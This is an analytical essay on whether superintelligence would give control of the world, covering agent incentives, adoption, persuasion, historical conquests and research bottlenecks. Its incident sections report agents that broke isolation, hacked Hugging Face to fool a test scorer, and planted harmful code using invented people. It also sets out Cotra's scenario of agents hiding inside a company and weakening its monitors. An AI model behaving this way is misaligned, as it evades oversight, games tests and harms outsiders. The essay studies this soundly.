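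K. Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his work on nanotechnology, questioned whether a superintelligence has to be an agent at all. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), he proposed comprehensive AI services, a large collection of systems in place of one mind with its own goals. Each system would do a limited job with limited resources and then stop. One might translate documents, another might design proteins, and others might develop new services on request. Together they could do everything people expect of a superintelligence, including research to improve the services themselves. But no single system would have a task that covered the whole world, so controlling the world would not be useful to any of them.

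Suppose a health ministry wanted to eliminate malaria. A single superintelligent agent given this goal would do whatever it judged necessary. Under Drexler's model, one service would propose several plans, a second would look for faults in them, officials would choose one, and other services would carry out parts of it. Each step would leave a record and end at a definite point. A service that ran out of budget would have no reason to seize more, because its job was to do what it could within the budget.

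The usual objection is that companies have a commercial incentive to build agents. A customer who wants a working program will pay more for a system that writes, tests and repairs it overnight than for one that makes suggestions and waits for approval, and every pause for a human decision slows the work. Thorstad lists strong incentives to build capable agents as a premise of philosopher Joe Carlsmith's argument about power-seeking AI. The market has already moved toward agents. OpenAI, for example, used up to 10,000 at once on the Navier–Stokes problem.

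Commercial pressure explains why companies build agents, but not why they would give them unlimited goals. A firm that buys an agent to write a program overnight wants it to finish the program, and loses money if it does something else. So buyers want agents that are persistent and independent within a task. Two incidents in July 2026 helped to show whether agents would stay within their tasks.

### Agents that exceeded their authority

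In July 2026 OpenAI was running tens of thousands of AI agents on a test of hacking skill. OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI invited outside researchers to investigate. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counts more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. About 95% of the agents involved were copies of an internal research model that OpenAI didn't intend to release, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol.

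The agents were only trying to pass a test. The test's designers estimate that 30–40% of its target programs are impossible to exploit in the way the instructions require, and agents given impossible tasks began to look for other ways to pass. They soon worked out how to produce correct answers without solving the tasks, but they wrongly expected the automatic scorer to check how they had got those answers, so they tried to learn how to fool it. METR judged that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to understand how the scorer worked, rather than to steal answers. OpenAI had never switched on that check, so the agents could have got full marks on the first night by submitting the answers they already had.

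This is good evidence for the modest version of instrumental convergence. Nobody trained these agents to want other people's passwords or computers, but they acquired both because doing so looked useful for passing a test. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, lists shared infrastructure and credentials among the agents' lesser reasons for joining the attack. Of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90% took part.

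Unlike the agent in Turner's theorem, several of these agents volunteered for experiments that ended their own runs early, so that others could learn how the scorer worked. Some had little to lose, because they thought the scorer would fail them anyway. But an agent that gives up its own run for the group is not simply preserving itself, and a theory of single agents would not account for this behaviour. The agents' behaviour also counts against Drexler's model. Each agent was much like one of his services, with a single task, a limited budget and, supposedly, no contact with the others, yet they organised themselves into teams with coordinators.

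The incident also weakens Thorstad's argument from GPT-4o, which he published in June. The agents often recognised in their written reasoning that hacking a real company had nothing to do with their assignment, but most carried on, according to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026). One refrained, on ethical grounds, from deleting or restarting Hugging Face's systems but kept using the access it had gained. Only a handful considered alerting OpenAI, and none did. A model that can explain why an action is wrong may do it anyway under pressure to complete a task, so its answers to hypothetical questions are weak evidence of how it will act. Thorstad could fairly respond that even these agents showed some restraint, and that breaking into a company falls far short of disempowering humanity.

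Two weeks later the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found something similar in its own testing. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in 9 of its 43 runs (about 21%), and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs. A single agent took most of the actions in one sustained effort. In the worst case, an agent tried to slip harmful code into a public software project and invented people to vouch for it. A human reviewer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

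AISI concluded that the agents did these things to complete the exercise. It had deliberately given them internet access and switched off the developers' filters against misuse, and it hadn't told them to leave outsiders alone. Some of the instructions also mistakenly implied that there was no legitimate solution, though agents sometimes misbehaved even when they had everything they needed. AISI can't yet determine how far the agents understood that the people were real. The 21% comes from one model under unusual conditions, so it shouldn't be applied to ordinary use.

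In both incidents, capable agents used unauthorised means, on a large scale in one case and with sustained deception in the other. Neither incident shows an agent that wanted control beyond what its task seemed to require. METR describes one leading coordinator that hoped Hugging Face's systems might be connected to its own test and appeared to lose interest when other agents found no connection, though its record ends soon afterwards. Greenblatt reports that the agents "only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans", since their main target was the scorer. An agent seeking power would have had strong reasons to stay in Hugging Face's systems and hide from people.

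Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, takes a much darker view in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026). Writing in a personal capacity, she says that, compared with the cheating researchers had seen six months earlier, the incident felt more than halfway to a full AI takeover. She imagines a group of agents that hides inside an AI company, brings in newer models and weakens the systems meant to detect it. As the company hands over more work, the group gains control of how the company develops AI. By then, governments and armies might depend on the company's products. She expects agents to be capable of the first step, hiding inside a company, within about six months. One reader of her essay suggested a simpler explanation for the incident, that the agents were just trying very hard to finish their tasks.

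The two views are more compatible than they look, because instrumental convergence predicts that attempts to gain control would grow out of attempts to finish tasks. They differ on whether those attempts would keep growing. Passing a test requires limited power, and controlling a government would not have helped the July agents. An agent with an open-ended goal, such as keeping a company ahead of all its competitors for decades, might always find more power useful. Cotra's forecast depends on agents having such goals or coming to value the group for its own sake. She notes that many of the July agents were eager to help their peers even when it did nothing for their own tasks, which is some evidence that agents could come to value the group in this way.

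The evidence has limits that matter for this disagreement. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI asked the outside investigators to examine only July 7 to 13, and METR's agreement excluded the question of whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances. The investigators had far too much material to read, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it. Copies of that model had taken part in the attack, and the investigators couldn't rule out that it misled them.

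### When the principal wants control

The premise would also be true if the people who direct AI systems used them to seek control, whatever the machines' own motives. People have long wanted to rule the world, or as much of it as they could. LeCun's argument undermines the claim that machines would seek control, but it supports the claim that people would, because if evolution gave humans a drive to dominate, the people who direct AI systems have it. Thorstad observes that very few people seek power over all of humanity, partly because most find the prospect unappealing. That is true of people in general, but leaders of governments and large companies are not a random sample, and the premise would hold if just one of them had the leading system and sought that power.

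Rendall and colleagues expect states to demand AI that serves their own interests rather than humanity's. They add that states that don't prioritize power are likely to lose influence to those that do, so the most ambitious states would gradually come to control the most powerful systems. This is plausible, but wanting more influence is a much weaker aim than wanting control of the world. The United States did not use its nuclear monopoly to rule other countries. Still, fear might lead a government that was content with its place in the world to try to take control, if it believed a rival was about to do so.

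The objections to machine ambition don't rule out a person using AI to seize power, and if some of them are correct, this is more likely. The AI services Drexler describes would suit a would-be ruler well, because they would plan, design weapons and analyse intelligence without developing purposes of their own. If engineers made an AI perfectly obedient, it would not seize power for itself, but it would obey an order to seize power for somebody else.

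Thorstad's hope that models absorb human morality is the exception, since a model with firm moral principles might also refuse to help a tyrant. But the principal can influence how engineers train the model and which safeguards they leave on. AISI ran its tests without the developers' filters, so a principal need not use the same version of a model as the public. If a model refused to help, a ruler could order a different one, provided enough engineers were willing to build it.

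The debate about machine motives may make little difference to the probability that something would aim at control. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 20% chance that the leading system would seek control for itself and, if it didn't, a 30% chance that its principal would. The probability that one or the other would seek control is then 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.3, or 44%. If the sceptics persuaded someone to lower the first figure to 2%, the total would still be about 31%.

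The July incidents suggest a third case, between these two. OpenAI and AISI set the goals, and the agents chose means that neither had approved. A government might tell a superintelligence to make sure that no foreign power could ever threaten the country, intending only to improve its defences. But the surest way to carry out that order is to remove every other country's ability to threaten anyone. An agent that chose unapproved means, as the July agents did, might start doing this before any minister had decided to seek control of the world.

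## Whether capability becomes authority over institutions

To control the world, a superintelligence, or a ruler who owned one, would need armies, ministries and banks to carry out their decisions. The third premise is that superintelligence would bring that authority over them. Patel's point that presidents owe their power to authority and trust makes this look hard for a machine, which starts with neither. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor have developed the objection furthest, in a 2025 essay, *AI as Normal Technology*, which argues that AI affects the world only as far as people put it to use.

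### From invention to adoption

Narayanan and Kapoor divide the path from a new AI method to a changed society into four stages. Narayanan gives an example of each in a talk with the same title as their essay, *AI as Normal Technology*.

| Stage | Example | What slows it |
|---|---|---|
| New methods | Large language models | Unsolved research problems |
| Products | An AI code editor | Making a capable model reliable and useful for a particular job |
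| Early adoption | People creating simple apps with AI | The time users need to learn |
| Adaptation | Extreme personalisation | Changes to organisations, laws and norms, which people often have to make together |

The later stages depend on the earlier ones and usually take longer. *Lab vs. Life*, a commentary on the essay, quotes Narayanan and Kapoor's view that events will unfold on a "timescale of decades". They expect 2027 to look "pretty much like the world in 2025" and decline to describe 2035. By contrast, *AI 2027*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and others, describes a laboratory that develops superintelligence in relative isolation from the rest of society.

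Narayanan and Kapoor don't think a more intelligent system could avoid these delays by reasoning, because the causes lie outside it. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, their follow-up from September 2025, gives the example of air traffic control, which still uses mid-20th-century technology despite the obvious and enormous costs. Better software can't fix that until the institutions involved agree to install it. They apply the same reasoning to AI that improves itself, which they don't expect to lead to superintelligence. In a footnote, though, they concede that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI does improve itself.

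They also warn against confusing access with use. Almost a year after OpenAI added "thinking" models to ChatGPT, fewer than 1% of users chose them on any given day. Most American doctors use AI, but that includes tasks like transcribing dictated notes. The share who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose only from 11% in 2023 to 12% in 2024.

The objection is weaker on authority than on economic growth. Narayanan and Kapoor write that many limits on AI's power "are (and should be) external to those systems", and they call their position "as much a prescription as a prediction". A law that requires a human officer to approve every air strike is an external limit, and making the targeting system more intelligent doesn't remove it. But a legislature could quickly repeal that law, so the premise depends partly on whether people would give up such limits.

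### What the adoption figures show

Figures from 2026 mostly fit the slow pace. In July, 22% of American firms told the Census Bureau they used AI, up from 18% when it asked the same question eight months earlier. At that rate, the share would reach half in early 2031. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, the share of companies reporting any effect on operating profit was flat at 37%.

The economists Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that gains from AI similarly shrank from one stage of work to the next. According to MIT Sloan, AI raised programmers' coding activity by up to 180%, but releases of finished software rose by only 30%, and downloads did not rise to match. Writing code was evidently not the main limit on releases. Someone still had to decide what to build, check that it worked and find people who wanted it.

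These are averages over a whole economy, but an attempt to control the world would require only a few institutions to adopt AI, such as an army, an intelligence service or an AI company. AI companies have adopted it much faster than other firms, as the surge in OpenAI's use of AI coders showed.

Profit is also a poor guide to how much authority people have given up. McKinsey found that 40% of companies with revenue above $1 billion were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier, but the share seeing any effect on profit had not changed. Managers can evidently hand work to machines before doing so raises profit. The survey doesn't show how much those agents are allowed to decide on their own, though, and some tasks, such as sorting invoices, involve very little authority.

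An AI can also get into an institution that hasn't adopted it. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents got into Hugging Face although nobody there had chosen to let them in. They gained passwords and access to computers, but nobody at the company began taking orders from them.

### Forecasting

Officials might surrender authority sooner to an AI that could forecast events far better than their own experts, or persuade them to do almost anything. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI "will not be able to meaningfully outperform trained humans" at "forecasting geopolitical events (say elections)" or at "persuading people to act against their own self-interest". They expected this to hold particularly for teams of people, especially if they use simple automated tools. They argued that both tasks have a high "irreducible error", which comes from chance and which no forecaster or persuader can remove,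 and that trained people already perform close to that limit.

AI has nearly caught up with the best human forecasters. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, a summer 2026 essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, combines several measurements by Metaculus. It puts the best AI systems at about 31 points on the site's scale and top professionals at 36. AI is gaining 0.9 points a month, which would close the gap in about six months. These systems are ordinary language models inside software that leads them through a long research process. One took five minutes and $8 to estimate a 7% chance that Americans would catch half as many colds by 2040. A human expert estimated 5–10%.

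In the spring round of the Metaculus Cup, a tournament of about fifty questions, people took the first two places and a bot from Preseen came third. Partway through the summer round, the same bot was 40th. Later in 2026, a bot reportedly won the Cup. Metaculus users had put the chance of a bot winning at 15% for the summer round and 95% for at least one round before 2030.

A win is impressive, but it doesn't refute Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction, which was only that AI would not get meaningfully ahead of people. If the serious contenders were ten people and ten bots of exactly equal skill, a bot would win half of all tournaments, so a win is unsurprising once AI has drawn level. Narayanan and Kapoor also had teams in mind, while Cup entrants compete individually. A better test is whether the monthly gains continue after AI passes the top professionals. According to the Astral Codex Ten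 essay, we should have a good idea of the answer within a year and a decisive answer within two.

In their guide, Narayanan and Kapoor explain that people owe their abilities to mastery of their tools, including AI, so better AI will often improve human performance too. But if the human team could consult the best AI forecaster, it could always match that forecaster by copying its answers, and the prediction could not be proved wrong. The original wording allowed only "simple automated tools", and the prediction is worth testing only under that condition.

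Whether trained people are near the limit probably also depends on the question. *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?*, from the same blog, contrasts sports results, which depend heavily on luck, with whether AI will take most human jobs by 2050. Someone who understood AI and economics perfectly could know nearly everything relevant to the question about jobs. A would-be ruler would face questions of both kinds. Whether a particular general will obey an illegal order may depend on his mood that morning, but a better model could largely predict how a blockade would affect a country's steel output.

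A good forecast also has to persuade someone. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* predicts that people will stubbornly refuse to trust AI forecasting systems. Its author then describes asking two of these systems about a treaty between the United States and China to slow AI, enforced by monitoring data centres. They gave it a 1% and a 2.2% chance. He supports a movement that has put its money and energy into such a treaty, and he admits that he decided the question was outside the systems' competence.

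### Persuasion

The evidence against Narayanan and Kapoor is stronger on persuasion. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In three of the experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. The researchers compared the change in these ratings with the change among participants who had chatted about something unrelated to politics.

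| Human persuaders | Their effect (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters, including 4 world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters had chosen the issues themselves and done about eight hours of paid research, and the best stood to win £1,000. For the coaching, 43 of them practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. They improved slightly, but that could be chance. None of the 275 people tested beat the AI's average by more than chance would explain.

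The AI won mainly by writing more. It replied in under a second with 294 words on average, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human speed and length, it only tied with the coached debaters. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted the conversation's effect better than the number of accurate claims did, and participants mostly couldn't tell which claims were false.

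In the fourth experiment, participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years increased the average gift by about 7p. The AI increased it by about 21p.

These results don't quite contradict Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction as they worded it. Someone who changes her mind about a policy hasn't acted, let alone against her own interest. The donations come closer, since giving is an action that costs money, but the most anyone could lose was £1, and many people are glad to help a children's charity. Their reason for the prediction holds up less well. If trained people were already near the limit at persuasion, an AI could not have beaten world champions by half again as much as the champions moved anyone. They argue in their guide that forecasting differs from chess because computing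 speed gives no decisive advantage, but speed seems to be most of the advantage in persuasion by text.

The effects also faded. When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to indistinguishable from zero. After about four and a half months, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation decision. Hackenburg and colleagues don't know whether repeated conversations would make the change last.

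An army officer whom an AI asked to join a coup would be much harder to persuade than these volunteers. He would risk prison, have time to think, and talk to colleagues he had known for years. The experiments tested strangers who had agreed to chat, and Hackenburg and colleagues caution that the AI may not outperform human persuaders whom the audience already trusts. The case from AISI's testing points the same way, since a human reviewer refused the harmful code even though the agent had invented people to vouch for it.

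An actor who wanted authority might gain more from owning a persuasive AI that millions of people consult than from using one to win over a particular general. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that even if everyone has equal access, the companies supplying the models can choose which positions the models argue for. A supplier could influence a whole country's debates this way, though a competitor's model could argue the other side.

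### Handing authority over

People might also give AI authority without any persuasion, because refusing would put them at too great a disadvantage. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that this could happen through small improvements in AI, with no sudden leap in capability and no system that seeks power.

"Gradual Disempowerment" argues that economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well partly because they depend on people to function. Workers receive about 60% of American national income, a share that has been stable for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP. Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, which has given even autocrats a reason to educate their people and keep them reasonably content. If machines did the work, wages would stop being most people's source of income and influence. A state funded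 by taxes on AI profits would have much less reason to care what its citizens wanted.

Competition would drive the change. A company that required human approval for every AI decision would lose business to one that didn't, and people would stop training for jobs they expected machines to take. Kulveit and colleagues think politics would struggle to correct this, because the companies that gained from automation could use their profits to influence laws and public opinion. In a mild version, people would live comfortably but decide very little. In an extreme one, they could no longer afford land, energy or food, because AI systems would put the same resources to more profitable use.

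The adoption figures suggest that this process has barely begun. If most companies see no effect of AI on their profits, those that do without it are not yet at much of a disadvantage. But slow adoption doesn't rule out the outcome. *AI is Not Normal Technology* accepts that Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to right than wrong about the labour market in 2035, but argues that AI might still change what it means to be human more than any earlier technology has. People could hand over one decision after another during the decades of gradual adoption that Narayanan and Kapoor expect.

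*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted technological progress. People would keep their bargaining power if AI progress stalled while some essential work still required them. Kulveit and colleagues' argument requires machines to compete with people in nearly every role, which is close to the stricter definitions of AGI. It does not require an intellect far beyond the human level, let alone one that could outwit a government.

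Gradual disempowerment would give power to many competing companies, agencies and AI systems, quite possibly with none of them in charge. Humanity could therefore lose control of the world without anyone gaining it. This is a reason to worry about advanced AI, but it gives little support to the claim that whoever reaches superintelligence first would control the world.

### Replacing the people rulers depend on

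A small group seeking power could deliberately remove the same dependence on people by replacing them with machines. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners tried to take power in Moscow and planned to have an elite KGB unit storm the Russian parliament building. The unit's officers balked, and the coup collapsed after three days. If machines had replaced those officers, the coup leaders would not have needed their consent.

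*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes three ways this danger could arise. The head of a state or company could replace staff with AI systems personally loyal to that leader. Someone could build a secret loyalty into systems that an army or government later adopts. Or a few people could have sole access to AI that surpasses human experts at strategy, hacking and weapons design, and use it to plan and carry out a coup.

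Only sole access to far better AI resembles the usual claim about superintelligence. A loyal AI that replaces a person only has to do that person's job. A robot guard that could hold a street as well as an average conscript would make the conscript's refusal irrelevant, and an AI clerk of ordinary competence could process arrest warrants that a human clerk might leak. Hiding a secret loyalty would take skill, but the engineer who planted it could supply that skill.

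The deployment objection applies here too, since the machines would have to be in service before anyone could use them for a coup. Procuring weapons takes years, and legislatures and generals can refuse to give software control of them. But an army is a hierarchy, so one commander can order all of it to adopt a technology, whereas nobody can order a whole economy to do so. Safeguards are easier to adopt before the machines are in service. The obvious ones are to require military AI to obey the law over its commander's orders, to let outsiders inspect it for hidden loyalties, and to keep several institutions supplied with comparable systems. Davidson and colleagues recommend measures of this kind.

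A leader who dismissed the people who could disobey him would also lose the people who could check on the AI. If the AI was less loyal than he thought, he would find out too late to do anything about it, and the coup would have given the AI control of the state.

Superintelligence is not necessary for taking over a country, since people did that for thousands of years without any AI. Taking over the world is different, because replacing disobedient soldiers gives a ruler no authority over foreign armies. A great lead in capability may therefore matter much more between states than within one. The order of events in the slogan could also be reversed, with a group using mediocre AI to capture a leading state and then using that state's resources to win the race to superintelligence.

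### The Spanish conquests as a test

The conquistadors, whom Hendrycks and colleagues used as a comparison, are the best-known case of a small force with better technology taking authority over millions. In a 2020 essay, Kokotajlo argued from such cases that a takeover may not require an overwhelming advantage. The conquests are a useful test because some attempts succeeded and others failed.

Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers, 16 horses and a few cannon. The city-state of Tlaxcala, an enemy of the Aztecs, fought him and then joined him. In 1520 the Aztecs drove the Spaniards out of their capital, Tenochtitlan, and killed hundreds of them, although the Spaniards still had their steel, guns and horses. The survivors retreated to Tlaxcala. Smallpox then swept the region and killed the Aztec ruler. When Cortés besieged Tenochtitlan in 1521, he had roughly 900 Spaniards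 and tens of thousands of indigenous allies, by some estimates well over 100,000.

Existing institutions mattered more in Peru. In 1532 Francisco Pizarro's 168 men ambushed and captured the Inca ruler Atahualpa, who had just won a civil war. Horses and steel explain how so few could kill thousands of his mostly unarmed attendants without being overwhelmed. The empire then filled a room with gold because Atahualpa's subjects kept obeying his orders for months while he was a prisoner, which let the Spaniards rule through him. They later installed another Inca, Manco, who rebelled in 1536 and besieged Cusco with a vast army. Fewer than 200 Spaniards held out there with the help of indigenous allies. The Spaniards governed day to day through local lords, who had collected labour and tribute for the Incas and now did so for Spain.

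The historian Matthew Restall, in *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* (2003), attributes the conquest mainly to disease and divisions among the indigenous peoples, with steel weapons as a further factor. Events in Chile support him on the limits of technology. The Spaniards had much the same technological lead there as in Peru, but the Mapuche had no emperor to capture and no central administration to take over. They adopted the horse, killed the Spanish governor in 1553 and kept most of their territory independent until the 19th century.

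The Spaniards still needed their technology. Without it, they would probably have died in their first battles, and the Tlaxcalans would have had less reason to ally with them. But it let them join other people's conflicts, and those people supplied most of the force. An AI without an army could gain authority in the same way, by helping a faction that has one. Gloor's scenario, in which a superintelligence offers itself to governments with little to lose, follows this pattern closely.

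The precedent is less reassuring for the allies. The Tlaxcalans had good reason to join Cortés, who helped them defeat the Aztecs. They could have destroyed his beaten army when he returned to them in 1520. Spain rewarded them with privileges that other indigenous peoples did not get, but it also ruled them for the next three hundred years.

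## Whether physical resources would hold it back

The fourth premise is that a superintelligence would turn thought into material strength before rivals caught up or attacked. Even a ruler obeyed by every army and ministry in his own country would need steel, electricity and time to overpower the rest of the world. Whether a superintelligence could gain that strength soon enough depends on how well extra thinking makes up for a shortage of everything else.

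### When one input limits another

Economists describe this problem with a production function, a formula that gives the output from any combination of inputs. A widely used version has a constant elasticity of substitution:

Y = [a × L^((σ−1)/σ) + (1 − a) × X^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

- Y is output, such as goods or research results.
- L is cognitive labour, the thinking that people and AI systems do.
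- X is the quantity of other inputs, such as machines, energy and laboratory time.
- a is a weight between 0 and 1 that sets how much cognitive labour counts relative to the other inputs.
- σ (sigma) is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace the other. If thinking becomes 1% cheaper relative to the other inputs, a firm that minimises its costs will use about σ% more of it relative to them.

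Suppose the weights are equal, the elasticity is 0.5 and the other inputs stay fixed at 1. The formula becomes Y = 2L/(L + 1). One unit of cognitive labour gives one unit of output, and ten units give 20/11, or about 1.8. Output approaches 2 as labour grows without limit. When the elasticity is exactly 1, the original formula divides by zero, so economists use its limit, Y = L^a × X^(1−a). Ten units of labour then give the square root of 10, or about 3.2.

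| Cognitive labour | Output if σ = 0.5 | Output if σ = 1 | Output if σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1.8 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| 100 | 1.98 | 10 | 30 |
| Unlimited | 2 | Unlimited | Unlimited |

Economists call inputs complements if their elasticity of substitution is below 1 and substitutes if it is above 1. With complements, a superintelligence that did a million times as much thinking as its rivals might produce less than twice as much. But that limit applies only while the other inputs stay fixed. If all inputs rise tenfold, output rises tenfold at any elasticity.

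### Computing power as a brake on AI research

In AI research, the fixed input may be computing power. A thousand automated researchers could propose a thousand changes to a training method within an hour, but they would need chips to find out which changes worked. Cunningham and colleagues note that companies need computing power to run AI researchers, test their ideas and train the resulting models, and a shortage for any of these purposes could slow progress. A company that uses more of its chips to run researchers has fewer left for their experiments.

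Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate the elasticity of substitution between computing power and researchers, using data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek for 2014 to 2024. Computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay over those years. If the two are good substitutes, the companies should have responded by using far more computing power per employee, and they did. The estimated elasticity was 2.58, high enough for extra researchers to make up for scarce chips.

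Whitfill and Wu then repeated the calculation with a different input, the number of experiments a company could run at close to the size of its best models. Models grew so quickly that each of these experiments became more expensive even as computing power became cheaper. The estimated elasticity was −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

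The two estimates lead to opposite forecasts. With an elasticity above 1, a software explosion is possible whenever r, the return to research in the standard model, is above 1. With an elasticity of 1, extra researchers count only in proportion to labour's weight in research. That is why allowing for scarce chips sharply lowered Ho and Whitfill's estimates of r. With an elasticity below 1, an explosion would require improvements to become easier to find as software got better. In that case human researchers could eventually have caused one without help from AI, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

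Neither estimate deserves much confidence. Both use only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Whitfill and Wu also didn't know how much computing power most of the companies used for research, so they assumed it was always a third of what went into training, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. The second estimate therefore treats the number of large experiments as constant, although the aim was to learn how companies adjust it. The first estimate looks doubtful because the answer changed when the size of training runs was taken into account, which should not have happened if the estimate were right.

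Epoch AI says it knows of no good estimate of the elasticity of substitution in AI research, meaning how easily one input can replace another. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, quotes Epoch on this in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?*. Epoch suggests looking at the rest of the economy, where inputs are often complements. That evidence is some guide, but economists have mostly measured these elasticities over modest changes, and nobody has observed what happens when one input grows a millionfold.

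Better researchers might also get more from each chip. If experiments at a thousandth of full size reliably predicted full-size results, the same chips would allow a thousand times as many experiments. Whitfill and Wu point out that a fixed gain like this would not change whether an intelligence explosion occurs. To change that, AI systems would have to keep getting better at learning from small experiments.

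A reader of *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, the Alignment Forum version of Forethought's essay, objects that both sides ignore whether computing power or labour is scarcer today. The reader imagines a world with our computing power but only one AI researcher, Bob, who thinks ten times more slowly than a typical employee of an AI company. Someone there could use the same formula to argue that billions of superintelligences would add little to what Bob achieves. That argument would be wrong. In the worked example, if labour starts at 0.01 instead of 1, output starts at about 0.02, and unlimited labour raises it a hundredfold to the same ceiling of 2. The reader adds that computing power has grown much faster than labour, so there is no reason to assume the two are in balance now.

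This is a good objection to any confident figure for the ceiling, but it doesn't show that there is no ceiling. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) doesn't settle the matter either, because its model covers only how AI labour replaces human labour and deliberately omits shortages of computing power for experiments and training. Forethought also examined the argument that AI would need millions of recorded examples of every job, which could take decades to collect, but doubted that a lack of data would stop an intelligence explosion.

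If experiments are the main limit, the first company to automate its researchers will gain little unless it also has more chips than its rivals. Its lead would then depend on chips, which other governments can count and try to restrict.

### The marginal returns to intelligence

Outside AI research, many more inputs could be in short supply. Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace*, borrows the economists' idea of marginal returns, the extra output from one more unit of an input. An air force that has run out of planes gains little by hiring pilots. He proposes asking the same question about intelligence: how much does being smarter help with a given task, and how soon? He lists five things that could limit the benefit:

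- The outside world moves at its own speed, and many experiments can't begin until earlier ones have finished.
- The necessary data may not exist. Particle physicists have many theories but too few accelerator results to choose between them.
- Some systems are chaotic, so even an extremely powerful AI could predict them only slightly further ahead than people can.
- Laws, habits and the need to avoid harming people slow many projects down.
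- Physical laws limit how many transistors fit on a chip and how little energy a computation can use.

In biology, experiments can take weeks on cells, months on animals, and years or even decades on people. Amodei nevertheless thinks that intelligence would gradually find ways around many of these limits. For example, it might develop laboratory methods that replace experiments on live animals. He estimates that more talented researchers could make the most important biological discoveries at least ten times as often. His evidence includes the gene-editing technique CRISPR. Biologists had known about the bacterial immune system behind it since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise that they could use it to edit genes.

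In the case of CRISPR, ideas seem to have been scarcer than equipment. But discoveries that scientists could have made earlier are easier to notice than ones that had to wait for better instruments, so a list of famous oversights probably exaggerates how much extra intelligence would help.

One of Amodei's limits rests on his assumption that a well-behaved AI would respect laws and avoid harming people. That limit would be weaker for someone trying to seize control. A ruler willing to test drugs on prisoners or build reactors without safety reviews could save years, but would still have to wait for the drugs to take effect and the concrete to set.

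*Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (Benjamin Jones, 2025) turns Amodei's question into a calculation by dividing research into tasks that people do and tasks that machines do. In the main example, the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5, and machines initially account for a third of spending. If machines became infinitely productive at their tasks, progress would become 2.25 times as fast. It would speed up by a factor of 1.5 because those tasks no longer caused delays, and by another 1.5 because the laboratory could spend the money it saved on the remaining tasks. But AI can't replace every telescope, centrifuge and building. If it improved only half of the machine tasks, even infinite intelligence would make progress just 1.44 times as fast.

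AI would help much more if it also took over people's tasks. The table shows the maximum acceleration if machines were infinitely good at every task they did.

| Share of human research tasks that AI takes over | Maximum speed of progress |
|---|---|
| None | 2.25 times |
| 25% | 4 times |
| 50% | 9 times |
| 90% | 225 times |

By this calculation, the breadth of a superintelligence's abilities matters more than how far it exceeds people at any one of them. Jones expects enormous gains in fields such as pure mathematics and software design, where nearly all the work is thinking, and possibly modest ones in drug development or particle physics. OpenAI's four days of work on the Navier–Stokes problem needed no laboratory, so it is a poor guide to how quickly an AI could develop a weapon that has to pass flight tests.

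Some evidence supports an elasticity of 0.5. Ahmadpoor and Jones estimated the strength of bottlenecks in hundreds of scientific and technological fields and found a median close to this value, although they studied differences between people rather than machines. Jones also observes that his computer can run in a minute a regression that would take him a lifetime by hand, yet economists' understanding of the economy has not improved nearly as much. This observation applies less to superintelligence, because the economist still has to choose the question and interpret the answer, and a superintelligence would do both itself.

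### Weak links in the economy

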